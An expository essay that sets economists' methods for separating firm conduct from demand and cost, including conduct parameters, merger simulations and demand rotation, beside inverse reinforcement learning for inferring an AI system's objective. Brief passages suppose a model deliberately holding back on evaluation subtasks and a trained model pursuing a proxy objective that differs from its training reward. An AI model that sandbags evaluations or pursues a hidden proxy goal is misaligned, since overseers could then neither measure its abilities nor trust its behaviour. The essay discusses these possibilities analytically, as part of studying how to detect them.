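# Can the economist's method for separating firms' conduct from demand and cost identify an AI system's objective?

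## Inferring conduct from prices and objectives from behaviour

Industrial economists usually have to infer how firms compete from prices and quantities, because firms seldom publish what an extra unit costs them to make. A high price may mean weak competition or high costs. Researchers who want to know what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is pursuing face a similar problem. They see what the system does, but the same actions can come from different mixtures of aim, ability and constraint. If the system leaves a task undone, it may have been unable to do it or may have been pursuing something else.

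Egg prices are a recent example of the economic problem. In March 2025 the average US price reached a record of about $6.23 a dozen. Producers blamed bird flu, which had forced farmers to slaughter millions of hens, while critics blamed the market dominance of big companies (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Egg producers will pay $3.3M and donate 53 million eggs*). The federal government and 17 states later sued three producers for coordinating to raise prices, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Prices and profits are consistent with either explanation. One of the three, Cal-Maine, made $1.22 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, but a perfectly competitive firm whose hens survived an epidemic would also do well out of the shortage. By May 2026 the price had fallen below $2.20, but by then an investigation had begun and flocks had recovered, so either could explain the fall. According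 to the Justice Department's (2026) summary, the complaint rests on evidence that an economist with only price data would not have, namely alleged agreements to place many bids, from several companies, in the hours before a market reporter published its daily egg quotation.

An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the AI problem. A language model moved step by step through a grid with walls towards a goal square. It chose the best available move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, which looks like limited ability. But when the researchers left a key in a grid with no door to unlock, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The moves alone could reflect either a weak navigator confused by a familiar object or an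 agent somewhat drawn to keys.

### Demand, cost and conduct

Demand is the relation between a good's price and the amount people buy. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and the markup is price minus marginal cost. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023), a paper on choosing between rival accounts of how firms compete, starts from the fact that price equals markup plus marginal cost. In practice, economists observe the price but not the markup or the marginal cost.

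The markup depends on demand and on conduct, meaning how firms compete and whose profits each firm considers when it sets its price or quantity. Four cases are standard. Under perfect competition, each firm takes the market price as given, and price equals marginal cost. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' quantities as given. The resulting price is above marginal cost and below the monopoly level, as the competition-policy site Centro Competencia explains. In the Bertrand model, each firm chooses a price, taking its rivals' prices as given. Under joint monopoly, the firms maximise their combined profit.

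For a market in which all firms sell the same good, economists often compress conduct into one number, the conduct parameter θ, which runs from 0 (perfect competition) to 1 (joint monopoly). Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, write the condition that ties it to price *P*, total quantity *Q* and marginal cost *MC*:

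*P* + θ × *Q* × (slope of demand) = *MC*

Because the slope is negative, selling one more unit lowers the price slightly, and the firms lose that amount on every unit they sell. θ is the share of this loss that they take into account. When θ is 0, they ignore the loss and price falls to marginal cost, and when θ is 1, they count all of it, as a monopolist would. With *N* identical Cournot firms and constant marginal cost, θ is 1/*N*, since each firm counts only the loss on its own sales.

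Suppose demand is *P* = 10 − *Q* and an economist observes a price of 6 and a quantity of 4. The slope is −1, so marginal cost must be 6 − 4θ. Marginal cost is 6, with no markup, if the firms compete perfectly (θ = 0), 4 if they are two Cournot firms (θ = 1/2), and 2 if they act as a joint monopoly (θ = 1). All three combinations of conduct and cost reproduce the observed price exactly, so the economist cannot tell from this observation which one is correct.

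The choice among them matters because competition authorities have to judge mergers before they happen. A merger simulation forecasts prices after a merger from estimated demand, inferred costs and an assumption about conduct. Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, noted that economists had by then used game-theory models in this way for more than a decade. Analysts who lack cost records infer marginal cost by subtracting the markup implied by their assumed conduct from the price, so a mistake about conduct causes a mistake about cost, and both affect the forecast. Matsumura and Otani observe that researchers often impose a model of competition because conduct is rarely identified without further information, such as detailed cost data. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) similarly objects that inferring conduct has required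 a model of demand and cost, and therefore many assumptions unrelated to conduct.

### Environment, policy, reward and planner

Computer scientists describe an agent's situation with a different vocabulary. The environment consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and how actions change the state. In the grid experiment, a state is a position on the grid, the actions are moves in four directions, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent's policy is its behaviour, given as the probability of each action in each state. (Economists normally use "policy" for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers.)

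A reward function gives a score to each state and action, and researchers use it to represent what an agent pursues. Rewards come over time, so an agent that plans ahead cares about a discounted sum,

*r*₀ + β*r*₁ + β²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks, by trial and error, for a policy that makes this sum large.

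Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To do so, it needs a planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy and that includes the agent's abilities, errors and biases. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this the behavioural model. The usual planners are simple ones in which the agent either always takes the best action or, under "Boltzmann rationality", takes better actions more often than worse ones. The problem can be written as policy = planner(reward). As in the problem about prices, the observer has the left-hand side and wants to infer one of the two things on the right.

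Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000 to model how people and animals learn and to find rewards for building capable agents, not to check on machines. The second purpose came to dominate. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but a person can demonstrate the task, and IRL can turn the demonstrations into a reward that a robot then learns from. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, IRL inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. In all this work the observed agent is a human, an animal or an expert worth imitating.

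Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to AI systems in *Insights from the Inverse*, which presented this as a novel application. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, using the output of a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from what the models wrote. Their inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. An advantage of this design is that the experimenters knew the training reward, the score used to train the models. But a trained model's own objective may differ from the training reward. For example, a model that had learned to avoid a certain list of words could earn a high score from the classifier, and its outputs on ordinary prompts might look the same as those of a model that had learned to avoid insults, whatever their wording.

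### Scarce data and non-identification

An unknown is identified if only one value of it could have produced the data. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are observationally equivalent, and no amount of such data can identify the unknown on which they differ.

Economists use outside changes to identify the parts of a model. Suppose someone wants to know how strongly egg buyers react to price. Comparing weeks with high and low prices would mislead them, because people want more eggs before Easter, so price and sales rise together. An outbreak of bird flu allows a better comparison because it changes supply. If it kills enough hens to raise the price from $3 to $4 a dozen, monthly sales might fall from 100 million dozen to 90 million. As long as buyers would still want the same number of eggs at any given price, both points lie on one demand curve, and a price rise of a third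 has cut purchases by a tenth. Bird flu is then an instrument, which is an outside source of variation that moves one part of a model (supply) and is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome (shifts in what buyers want).

The "if" in that argument is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects one part of a model and has no direct effect on another. It would fail if news of sick hens put some shoppers off. If those shoppers accounted for 4 million of the missing 10 million dozen, price would explain only 6 million, and the estimated effect of price would be too large by two thirds. The sales figures would be the same either way, so the economist has to defend the restriction with knowledge about shoppers. An instrument that works for demand also may not work for conduct. *Testing Firm Conduct* requires instruments that move markups and are uncorrelated with unobserved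 changes in cost, and it is doubtful that an epidemic among hens qualifies.

The first of two kinds of uncertainty is scarcity of data. With only a month of sales before and after the outbreak, the estimated response to price will be rough, because weather, holidays and chance also affect sales. Data from more outbreaks will make the estimate more precise.

Conduct in the invented market can remain unidentified even when the exclusion restrictions hold. Demand is now *P* = *a* − *Q*, where *a* varies with the season and affects only demand, while *c* is the part of cost that varies with the price of feed and affects only cost. In one version of the market, the producers form a joint monopoly and every unit costs *c*, so the condition for θ = 1 gives *a* − 2*Q* = *c*. In the other, they compete perfectly and marginal cost rises with output as *c* + *Q*, so the condition for θ = 0 gives *a*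 − *Q* = *c* + *Q*. These are the same equation. With *a* at 10 and *c* at 2, both markets sell 4 units at a price of 6, and when *a* rises to 12, both sell 5 units at 7. Both versions would fit a century of weekly prices equally well, however much the seasons and feed costs varied. A change in the slope of demand along with its level, known as a demand rotation, could distinguish them.

AI evaluations have the same problem. An agent that completes 30 tasks out of 100 may try every time and succeed at 30%, or try half the time and succeed at 60% of those. Another 10,000 runs of the same kind would measure the 30% very precisely but would not show which explanation is right. A different kind of evidence might help. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate each model's capabilities, then checks whether the model fully applies them to the whole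 task. Most models do not, especially when they have to gather information. This is rather like having a firm's cost records. However, the method depends on the model doing its best on the subtasks, and a model that holds back on the whole task might hold back there too.

Uncertainty from scarce data is easy to confuse with non-identifiability, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a range of plausible rewards for a language model instead of a single one. The range narrows as they add rounds of data, which they describe as reducing non-identifiability. But they assume a model in which the probability of preferring one text to another depends on the difference in their rewards multiplied by a fixed number α, which sets how sharply preferences follow rewards. Doubling α and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities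 unchanged, so a strong reward followed loosely fits the data as well as a weak one followed closely. The researchers deal with this by fixing α in advance, which is reasonable. The narrowing is informative about what remains uncertain after that, but most of it seems to come from making data less scarce.

Skalse and Abate avoid the confusion by studying IRL as if data were unlimited. Even then, wrong assumptions about the planner can produce wrong rewards, to a degree that depends on the planner assumed. Under all three standard planners they examine, a mistaken discount factor or a mistaken account of how actions change the state can lead to the wrong reward. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, behaviour alone cannot determine the reward at all.

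### The assumptions behind the method

Economists rely heavily on assumptions to separate conduct from cost. They assume that firms maximise profit, which amounts to knowing the planner in advance, and usually that the market is in an equilibrium where no firm would gain by changing its own choice. They need a separate estimate of demand and an outside change that affects only one part of the market. They also assume that firms behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying them. This last assumption may not hold even for firms. According to the complaint in the egg case, quotations "dropped significantly" once the producers knew of the investigation.

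Arghal and colleagues write that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its reward perfectly and keeps the same goal in new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. But an AI developer can run the same system thousands of times in situations of the developer's choosing, which no competition authority can do with an egg market. Rawat and Rust call such experiments a "luxury" that may establish identification where passive observation fails.

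Their survey, which sets IRL beside economists' models of individual choice over time, comes closest to a published comparison. Matching firms' conduct to an AI system's objective goes further. This match is a proposal that combines two separate literatures, and no established result supports it. Its usefulness depends on which assumptions separate conduct from demand and cost, and on whether those assumptions hold for a system whose behaviour results from training.

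## How merger simulation depends on assumed conduct

Competition authorities can sometimes judge a proposed merger by an earlier one in the same industry. Often no earlier merger is similar enough, and they can use merger simulation instead. Standard simulations assume a model of conduct, such as Bertrand pricing (*Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, 2025). Both the European Commission and merging firms have submitted simulations in European cases over the past 25 years, though less often since the late 2010s (Andrews and Ormosi, *Merger simulations in EU merger control*, 2025).

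### The procedure

Economists first estimate demand, meaning how much each product's sales fall when its price rises and how many of the lost buyers switch to each of the other products. They then make an assumption about how the firms compete and use it to work out the firms' marginal costs.

The reasoning relies on each firm having chosen its prices to maximise profit. Suppose a firm raises the price of one product slightly. It earns more on every unit it still sells, and it loses the markup on every unit that buyers no longer take. If it also owns a competing product, some of those buyers switch to that one, and the firm recovers part of the loss. At the most profitable price these effects add up to zero. Writing the condition for every product at once and solving for cost gives

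*c* = *p* + [*H* ∘ (∂*q*/∂*p*)′]⁻¹ *q*

Here *p*, *q* and *c* list the prices, quantities and marginal costs of all the products. ∂*q*/∂*p* is a table of demand slopes, whose entry in row *j* and column *k* is the change in sales of product *j* when the price of product *k* rises by one unit. The prime swaps rows and columns, so that each row contains the effects of one price on the sales of every product. The ownership matrix *H* has a 1 for products *j* and *k* if the firm that sets the price of *j* counts the profit on *k*, and a 0 if it ignores that profit. The symbol ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, which removes the effects that a firm ignores, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. The second term is negative because demand falls as price rises. It equals minus the markup, so the formula subtracts the markup from the price.

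Conduct enters through *H*. Under Bertrand pricing, *H* has a 1 wherever the same firm owns both products and a 0 elsewhere. Under joint monopoly, every entry is 1. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, also allow for partial coordination by replacing the zeros with a number between 0 and 1, the weight each firm puts on its rivals' profits. Fan and Sullivan, in *Measuring Competition with a Flexible Supply Model*, object that such a weight has little basis in theory, since it is unclear why an independent firm would count, say, half of a rival's profit. Firms might instead keep prices high because each fears a price war if it undercuts the others. Fan and Sullivan modelled that situation and found only one case in which it reduces to a fixed weight, where the products are identical, the firms are identical and demand is linear.

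To simulate the merger, the economist sets to 1 the entries of *H* that link the merging firms, lowers their costs if the merger is expected to bring savings, and solves for prices that satisfy the new conditions. A computer can find these prices by calculating the markups at the current prices, adding them to the costs to get new prices, and repeating until the prices settle.

Economists normally assume that a merger changes conduct only between the merging firms. The forecast then covers only "unilateral effects", which come from the merged firm's incentive to raise prices and from its rivals' separate responses. It leaves out "coordinated effects", in which the merger makes it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices high together.

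### One market, two forecasts

Consider two firms that sell one product each and face the demand

*q*ᵢ = 100 − 2*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ

Each of two firms loses two units of sales when it raises its own price by 1, and gains one unit when its rival does the same. Each charges 60 and sells 40 units.

If the firms compete as Bertrand firms, raising a price by 1 earns a firm 40 more on its existing sales but loses it two sales, each worth the markup 60 − *c*. At the profit-maximizing price, the gain equals the loss, so 40 = 2 × (60 − *c*), and marginal cost *c* must be 40. After a merger, one of the two lost sales goes to the owner's other product, so the same price rise loses the owner only one markup. When both prices are *p*, each product sells 100 − *p* units. The condition becomes 100 − *p* = *p* − 40, and the price rises to 70.

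Suppose instead that the firms were already setting prices jointly. Each then counted the unit that went to its partner, so the condition before the merger was 40 = 60 − *c*, and marginal cost must be 20. After the merger, 100 − *p* = *p* − 20, so the price stays at 60 because the firms are still setting prices jointly.

The prices, quantities and demand curve are the same in both versions, but the forecast price rise is about 17% in one and zero in the other. Intermediate assumptions give forecasts in between. For example, if each firm gives half weight to its rival's profit, marginal cost is about 33 and the price after the merger is about 67. All of these versions fit the existing market perfectly, and their predictions differ only when ownership changes. People who infer an AI system's objective face a similar problem when they predict what it will do in situations where nobody has yet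 observed it.

Even the price after the merger may not show whether the firms were competing before it. If the price stays at 60, the firms may already have been pricing jointly with a cost of 20, or they may have been Bertrand competitors with a cost of 40 that the merger cut to 20. Few mergers halve costs, so an economist who knew the industry would probably prefer the first explanation, but the choice would be harder if the second required a smaller saving.

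### Why demand needs its own estimate

The example took the demand curve as known. If the economist has to guess it, a wrong slope can hide a wrong assumption about conduct. Suppose the price is still 60, the quantity 40 and the cross-price slope 1, but buyers are more sensitive, so that a firm loses three units when it raises its price by 1. Firms that price jointly recover one of those units through the other product, so their net loss is two and their markup is 40/2 = 20. Bertrand pricing with the original slope of 2 also gives a markup of 20. Marginal cost is 40 in both cases, so the economist could not tell which was right even with full access to the firms' accounts. The forecasts still differ, since the Bertrand firms would raise their price to 70 after merging and the joint pricers would leave it at 60.

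An instrument for demand would separate the two cases. If a tax on one firm alone led it to raise its price by 1, its sales would drop by two units in one case and by three in the other. Economists therefore estimate demand separately before they turn to conduct. (In the AI problem, the agent's beliefs about its environment play the part of demand.)

Björnerstedt and Verboven faced this ambiguity with real data. In December 2008 the drug company GSK notified the Swedish competition authority that it planned to buy AstraZeneca Tika (AZT). The two companies were the only sellers of non-prescription paracetamol in Sweden. For the authority's investigation, Björnerstedt and Verboven estimated demand from monthly sales between 1995 and 2008, using two forms of demand. In the usual "unit demand" form, each buyer takes one unit of a preferred product, and buyers are more sensitive to the prices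 of expensive products. In the "constant expenditure" form, buyers spend a fixed share of their budget, and their sensitivity is much the same at all prices. A 1% price rise cut a product's sales by about 12% on average in the first form and by less than 3% in the second.

They combined each form with Bertrand pricing and with partial coordination, in which every firm gave its rivals' profits a weight of 0.75.

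| Demand | Conduct | Markup before merger, as share of price | Forecast price rise, no cost saving | Forecast price change, 25% cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant expenditure | Bertrand | 49% | 34.0% | 4.7% |
| Constant expenditure | Partial coordination | 76% | 28.4% | −0.1% |
| Unit demand | Bertrand | 16% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Unit demand | Partial coordination | 54% | 16.1% | 9.0% |

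Constant-expenditure demand with Bertrand pricing and unit demand with partial coordination imply similar markups, 49% and 54%, but the forecast price rises without cost savings are 34% and 16%. Partial coordination lowered the forecast under one form of demand and raised it under the other, so an economist who suspects some coordination cannot simply lower the forecast, even though the two-firm example might suggest doing so.

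Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred the constant expenditure form, partly because its markups were broadly in line with cost information from the merging firms. They thought the unit demand markups were too low, although one of these was 54%, which is higher than the 49% they accepted. The cost information was a weak guide to conduct, since they considered it compatible with markups of both 49% and 76%.

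The authority cleared the merger in April 2009. It expected the coming deregulation of Sweden's pharmacy monopoly to bring in new competitors, and wrote that the simulation had shown no significant price increases. Björnerstedt and Verboven point out that they forecast insignificant price increases only when they assumed large cost savings.

### Forecasts and actual prices

Paracetamol prices rose by 42%, mostly within a month of the merger. The merged firm raised them by selling packs of 20 tablets for almost what it had charged for 30. One leading product went from 41.5 kronor for 30 tablets to 38.5 kronor for 20. Relative to other painkillers, the increase was 35%, very close to the 34% that Björnerstedt and Verboven had forecast assuming Bertrand pricing and no cost savings. They chose this model before anyone knew the outcome, which makes the match more impressive. But the unit demand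 form with the same conduct would have predicted 13%, so the forecast's success depended at least as much on the choice of demand as on the choice of conduct.

The model was less accurate for individual firms and products. It forecast price rises of 60% for GSK and 21% for AZT, but the actual rises were 46% and 43%. The study attributes this to the mathematical form of the demand model, which makes a merged firm earn equal markups on all its products. For aspirin-based painkillers, which other firms sold, the model forecast an increase of 0.8%, but prices rose by 11%. Assuming partial coordination would have raised that forecast to 3% but made the paracetamol forecast worse. Higher costs may also have contributed, because Sweden's medicines regulator had ordered smaller packs for aspirin too. The published version of the study, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), considers both a cost increase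 and partial collusion as explanations. Neither version estimates what percentage of the error came from conduct, cost or demand.

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, tried to make such a division for five American airline mergers of the 1980s. Peters first simulated each merger in the standard way, then added information from after the merger to see how much of the gap between forecast and actual prices it could explain. The standard forecasts were generally inaccurate. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered six mergers, the change of ownership explained a large part of the price changes, and changes in marginal cost or conduct generally explained most of the rest. In the 2006 version, Peters concluded that departures from the assumed conduct were important. But they are difficult to separate from changes in cost, and the evidence that the supply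 side of the model as a whole was wrong is stronger than the evidence for any exact share due to conduct.

### Rivals outside the merger

The response of firms outside the merger can help with this difficulty. In 2008 the US Department of Justice approved MillerCoors, a joint venture that combined the American operations of the country's second- and third-largest brewers. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, the department expected lower shipping costs, because each firm could now brew its beer in the other's plants. The department also thought the two firms competed mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, and much less with each other. If the merger had only unilateral effects, large savings and limited competition between the partners would imply little risk of a large price rise.

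Miller and Coors prices rose abruptly after their joint venture began. Anheuser-Busch's prices rose too, although the venture had given it no new products or shipping savings. Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, tested and rejected the hypothesis that a move from one Bertrand equilibrium to another could explain the increases. They estimated that prices were 6 to 8% higher, and markups 17 to 18% higher, than they would have been under Bertrand competition. They attribute the gap to conduct, because their comparison changes only how the firms compete. They also cite documents suggesting that the venture may have made it easier to coordinate prices.

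Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2013), in *Efficiencies Brewed*, studied the same venture and found that higher concentration raised prices by about 2% on average and that cost savings offset nearly all of it. This can be true even if the big brewers began to coordinate across the whole country, because the study compared regions where the venture should have had large effects with regions where it should have had small ones. Nationwide coordination would have raised prices in all regions together, so a comparison between regions would largely miss it.

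Conduct may have departed from Bertrand pricing even before the venture. Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021), in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, modelled a market in which one brewer proposes a price increase and the others follow as long as none of them would gain by undercutting it. They estimated that this price leadership raised profit by 17% over Bertrand competition in 2006 and 2007, and by 22% in 2010 and 2011. If they are right, an analyst who assumed Bertrand pricing in 2007 would have overestimated the brewers' costs and missed the later change in conduct. In their simulations, mergers harmed consumers through coordination even when cost savings would have prevented any price rise under Bertrand competition.

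The combination of GSK's and Pfizer's consumer medicines shows a similar pattern. AlphaGalileo's *Company mergers can cut costs without cutting prices for consumers, study finds* reports researchers' estimates that the cost of supplying Pfizer products fell by 9.43% and their prices by 6.57%. GSK's prices rose by 3.25%, while those of Sanofi, a competitor outside the deal, rose by 8.55%. Unilab, a cheaper local producer, left its prices roughly unchanged. The researchers considered this consistent with greater coordination between the merged business and Sanofi, which need not involve an explicit agreement. A cost increase common to all sellers, though a simpler explanation, would not easily account for Unilab's steady prices.

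### When errors in cost and conduct cancel

After three later airline mergers, by contrast, fares hardly changed. In *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025) studied Delta's merger with Northwest, United's with Continental and American's with US Airways. They simulated the mergers with Bertrand pricing and the most generous savings they considered, in which the merged airline takes on the lower of the two partners' costs, and predicted that fares would fall by between 2.9 and 5.1%. They suggest that fares stayed stable either because the savings were small or because weaker competition cancelled out large savings. This makes it awkward for the airlines to claim large savings in court, because when fares are stable, larger savings imply a larger gain in market power.

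How wrong the Bertrand forecast appears depends on how one measures the mergers' actual effect on fares. A common method compares the change in fares on routes that both partners had flown with the change on similar routes that the merger did not affect. In one version, fares fell by 4 to 7.5%, which would make the Bertrand forecast look roughly right or even conservative. But the method assumes that fares on the two groups of routes would have followed parallel paths without the merger, and Aryal and colleagues found signs that they would not have. When they instead compared changes from one quarter to the next, the effect on fares almost disappeared. The case against the Bertrand forecast therefore depends on how good the evidence is that fares were stable.

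Tesoro's purchase of BP's Los Angeles refinery in 2013 allows a more direct comparison of conduct assumptions. In *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger*, Greenfield, Kreisle and Williams simulated its effect on gasoline prices with two models. In the standard Cournot model, every refiner considers how its output affects the price. In the alternative, only the large refiners do, and a fringe of other suppliers takes the price as given. The alternative implied more plausible profit margins before the merger. When they compared the forecasts with the estimated price effect, they could reject the standard model but not the one with the fringe. This is good evidence against the standard model's conduct assumption but weaker evidence for the alternative's, since other models might also have passed the test.

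### Errors in demand, and the record across many mergers

Some forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to conduct. *In Search of the Truth* (Knittel and Metaxoglou, 2011) fits a popular demand model, which lets buyers differ in their tastes, to data on cereals and cars. A computer has to search for the values that fit such a model best, and searches with different starting points or algorithms gave different estimates of demand and therefore different predicted prices after the merger. *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2008) assumes Bertrand pricing throughout and tries three demand systems on two mergers. One merger had raised prices and the other had not, but the simulations predicted a larger increase for the one that had not. The published version, *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013), again estimates that one merger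 raised prices moderately and the other had essentially no effect on them.

Two mergers are too few to evaluate merger simulation. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with outcomes for 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods. The forecast price changes were typically larger than the actual ones. Wrong assumptions about conduct could explain this. Firms that already coordinate have less to gain from merging, so a Bertrand simulation forecasts too large a price increase for them, as it did in the two-firm example. But leaving out cost savings from the merger would also make the forecast too large. Coordination that starts with the merger, as Miller and Weinberg found in beer, would make it too small. Economists therefore can't tell from the average error how often they assume the wrong conduct.

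Bhattacharya and colleagues also found that full simulations were better at picking out the mergers with large price changes than simpler approximations or presumptions based on market structure. Forecasts that are too high for every merger can still rank the mergers correctly, which may be enough for an authority deciding which ones to investigate. A correct ranking is less useful in court, where the question is often whether one particular merger will raise prices at all.

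## How economists tell conduct from cost

In the invented egg market, joint monopoly and perfect competition fitted the same data because the seasons moved the demand curve up and down without changing its slope. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed that if the slope changes too, prices and quantities can reveal conduct, even when the economist has no data on costs or profits and has to estimate both demand and cost. Other economists had already begun using market data to tell Cournot, Bertrand and collusive behaviour apart, and this six-page note justified the practice.

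### Rotating demand

The result follows from the condition given earlier, *P* + θ × *Q* × (slope of demand) = *MC*. Let demand be *P* = *a* − *bQ*, so that its slope is −*b*, and let marginal cost be *c* + *dQ*, where *d* is the amount by which it rises with each extra unit. Substituting and rearranging gives

*P* = *c* + (*d* + θ*b*) × *Q*

Economists call this the supply relation. When *a* changes, the market moves along this line, so an economist who observes several values of *a* can work out its slope, *d* + θ*b*. Changes in an input price reveal the demand curve and hence *b*. But the slope of the supply relation combines the effects of rising cost (*d*) and market power (θ*b*). If *b* and the slope are both 1, then *d* + θ = 1. Both versions of the egg market satisfy this equation (θ = 0 with *d* = 1, and θ = 1 with *d* = 0), and so does every combination in between.

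A change in *b* separates the two components, because *b* multiplies θ but does not affect *d*. If *b* rises from 1 to 2, the slope of the supply relation rises by θ.

When *b* is 1, a competitive industry with marginal cost 20 + *Q* and a monopolist with a constant marginal cost of 20 both produce (*a* − 20)/2 units, whatever the value of *a*. Suppose demand then changes from *P* = 100 − *Q* to *P* = 140 − 2*Q*. The new curve is steeper but passes through the old equilibrium, since buyers would still take 40 units at a price of 60. This is the demand rotation mentioned earlier.

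| Demand | Competitive industry, marginal cost 20 + *Q* | Monopolist, marginal cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *P* = 100 − *Q* | 40 units at 60 | 40 units at 60 |
| *P* = 120 − *Q* | 50 units at 70 | 50 units at 70 |
| *P* = 140 − 2*Q* | 40 units at 60 | 30 units at 80 |

After the rotation, the competitive industry still produces 40 units, because the price at that output still equals marginal cost. The monopolist cuts output to 30, because buyers have become less sensitive to price and each unit it withholds now raises the price by 2 instead of 1. An economist who sees the price rise to 80 can calculate that the supply relation now has a slope of (80 − 20)/30 = 2. The slope has risen by 1, so θ is 1. If the market had instead moved to about 34 units at a price of about 71, the slope would have been 1.5 and θ would have been one half.

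Real demand rarely rotates exactly around the old equilibrium, but the method doesn't require it to. Bresnahan suggests using two variables that affect demand. Buyers' income shifts the curve, and the price of a substitute both shifts it and changes how strongly buyers respond to price. The economist then regresses price on quantity, *Q*, and on *Q* multiplied by the current slope, *b*. The coefficient on *Q* is *d*, and the coefficient on *bQ* is θ. If *b* never changed, *Q* and *bQ* would be exactly proportional, and no regression could separate their effects.

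### Which changes in demand are enough

Bresnahan worked mainly with straight lines. In a companion paper of the same year, Lawrence Lau claimed to have found the general rule, which depends on how outside variables such as income and temperature enter the demand curve. If they matter only through a single combined index, demand is "separable", and according to Lau conduct cannot be identified, except under one special form of demand.

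For more than forty years economists treated Lau's rule as the general version of Bresnahan's result. Matsumura and Otani showed that it is wrong, and the rotation above illustrates why. Both demand curves have the form *P* = 60 + *b* × (40 − *Q*), with *b* equal to 1 for the original and 2 for the rotated curve. If income and temperature affect demand only through *b*, demand is separable, yet the change in *b* still distinguishes the monopolist from the competitive industry.

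In the corrected rule, conduct and cost are impossible to separate exactly when demand has the form

*P* = *Q*ᵅ × *r*(*X*) + *s*(*Q*)

where *X* stands for the outside variables, *r* and *s* can be any smooth functions, and α is any number except −1/θ. If α is 0, *X* moves the whole curve up or down by the same amount at every quantity, as the seasons did in the egg market. If α is 1, *X* changes the slope and leaves the intercept where it was. The form also covers a demand curve that economists often use for convenience, in which a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage and *X* changes only the overall level of sales.

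A change in slope alone is not enough to tell conduct from cost. Suppose demand is *P* = 100 − *bQ* and only *b* changes. A competitive industry whose marginal cost is 60 always charges 60. A monopolist whose marginal cost is 20 also always charges 60, because a monopolist facing straight-line demand sets its price halfway between its marginal cost and the highest price anyone would pay, which here is 100. Both sell 40/*b* units. The earlier rotation distinguished conduct from cost because it changed the intercept and the slope together.

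Matsumura and Otani prove the rule by showing that a false account of conduct can keep fitting the data only with a different cost function, which in most cases would have to change whenever demand did. In the rotation example, 30 units sell at 80 after the rotation. Someone who believes that the monopolist is really a competitive industry must conclude that marginal cost at 30 units is 80, because price equals marginal cost under perfect competition. But the same person had put it at 50 before the rotation, and only demand has changed since. Under the exclusion restriction, a variable that moves demand cannot also move cost, so this explanation fails. When demand has the form above, the false account can fit the data with a cost function that does not change with demand, so it cannot be ruled out. Lau used a similar conversion from one cost function to another but did not check whether the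 converted cost depended on the demand variables.

The exception, α = −1/θ, is easiest to see for a monopolist, whose θ is 1. Demand is then *P* = *r*(*X*)/*Q* + *s*(*Q*), so total revenue, *PQ*, is *r*(*X*) plus a term that does not involve *X*. A change in *X* therefore changes revenue by the same amount at every level of output, and the monopolist has no reason to change its output. Firms with any other conduct would change theirs, and this difference identifies θ.

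All this shows what an economist could learn from ideal data. The theorem assumes that the demand curve is already known and that there are no unobserved disturbances. It also relies on the exclusion restriction, which a heatwave, for instance, could violate. The heatwave might rotate demand for ice cream by making buyers less sensitive to price, but it also makes freezers more expensive to run. An economist who overlooked this would mistake part of the higher cost for market power.

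### Testing rival accounts of conduct

Most of the mergers discussed above involved products that differ from brand to brand, such as beers or painkillers. These markets have no single demand curve to rotate, but economists can use ownership as evidence of conduct, because a firm's incentives depend on who owns the closest substitutes for its products.

Bresnahan (1987), in *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, used this evidence to test whether a price war explained the unusual car market of 1955. American carmakers produced 45% more cars that year than in the years on either side, at lower prices for a given quality, although incomes had grown only mildly. His model places cars on a scale of quality, and each competes only with the cars just above and just below it. If firms compete, a car close to a rival's model has to sell for little more than its marginal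 cost, while a car surrounded by its own maker's models can keep a larger markup. If firms collude, the markup doesn't depend on who owns the neighbouring models. The collusive model fitted 1954 and 1956 better, and the competitive model fitted 1955 better.

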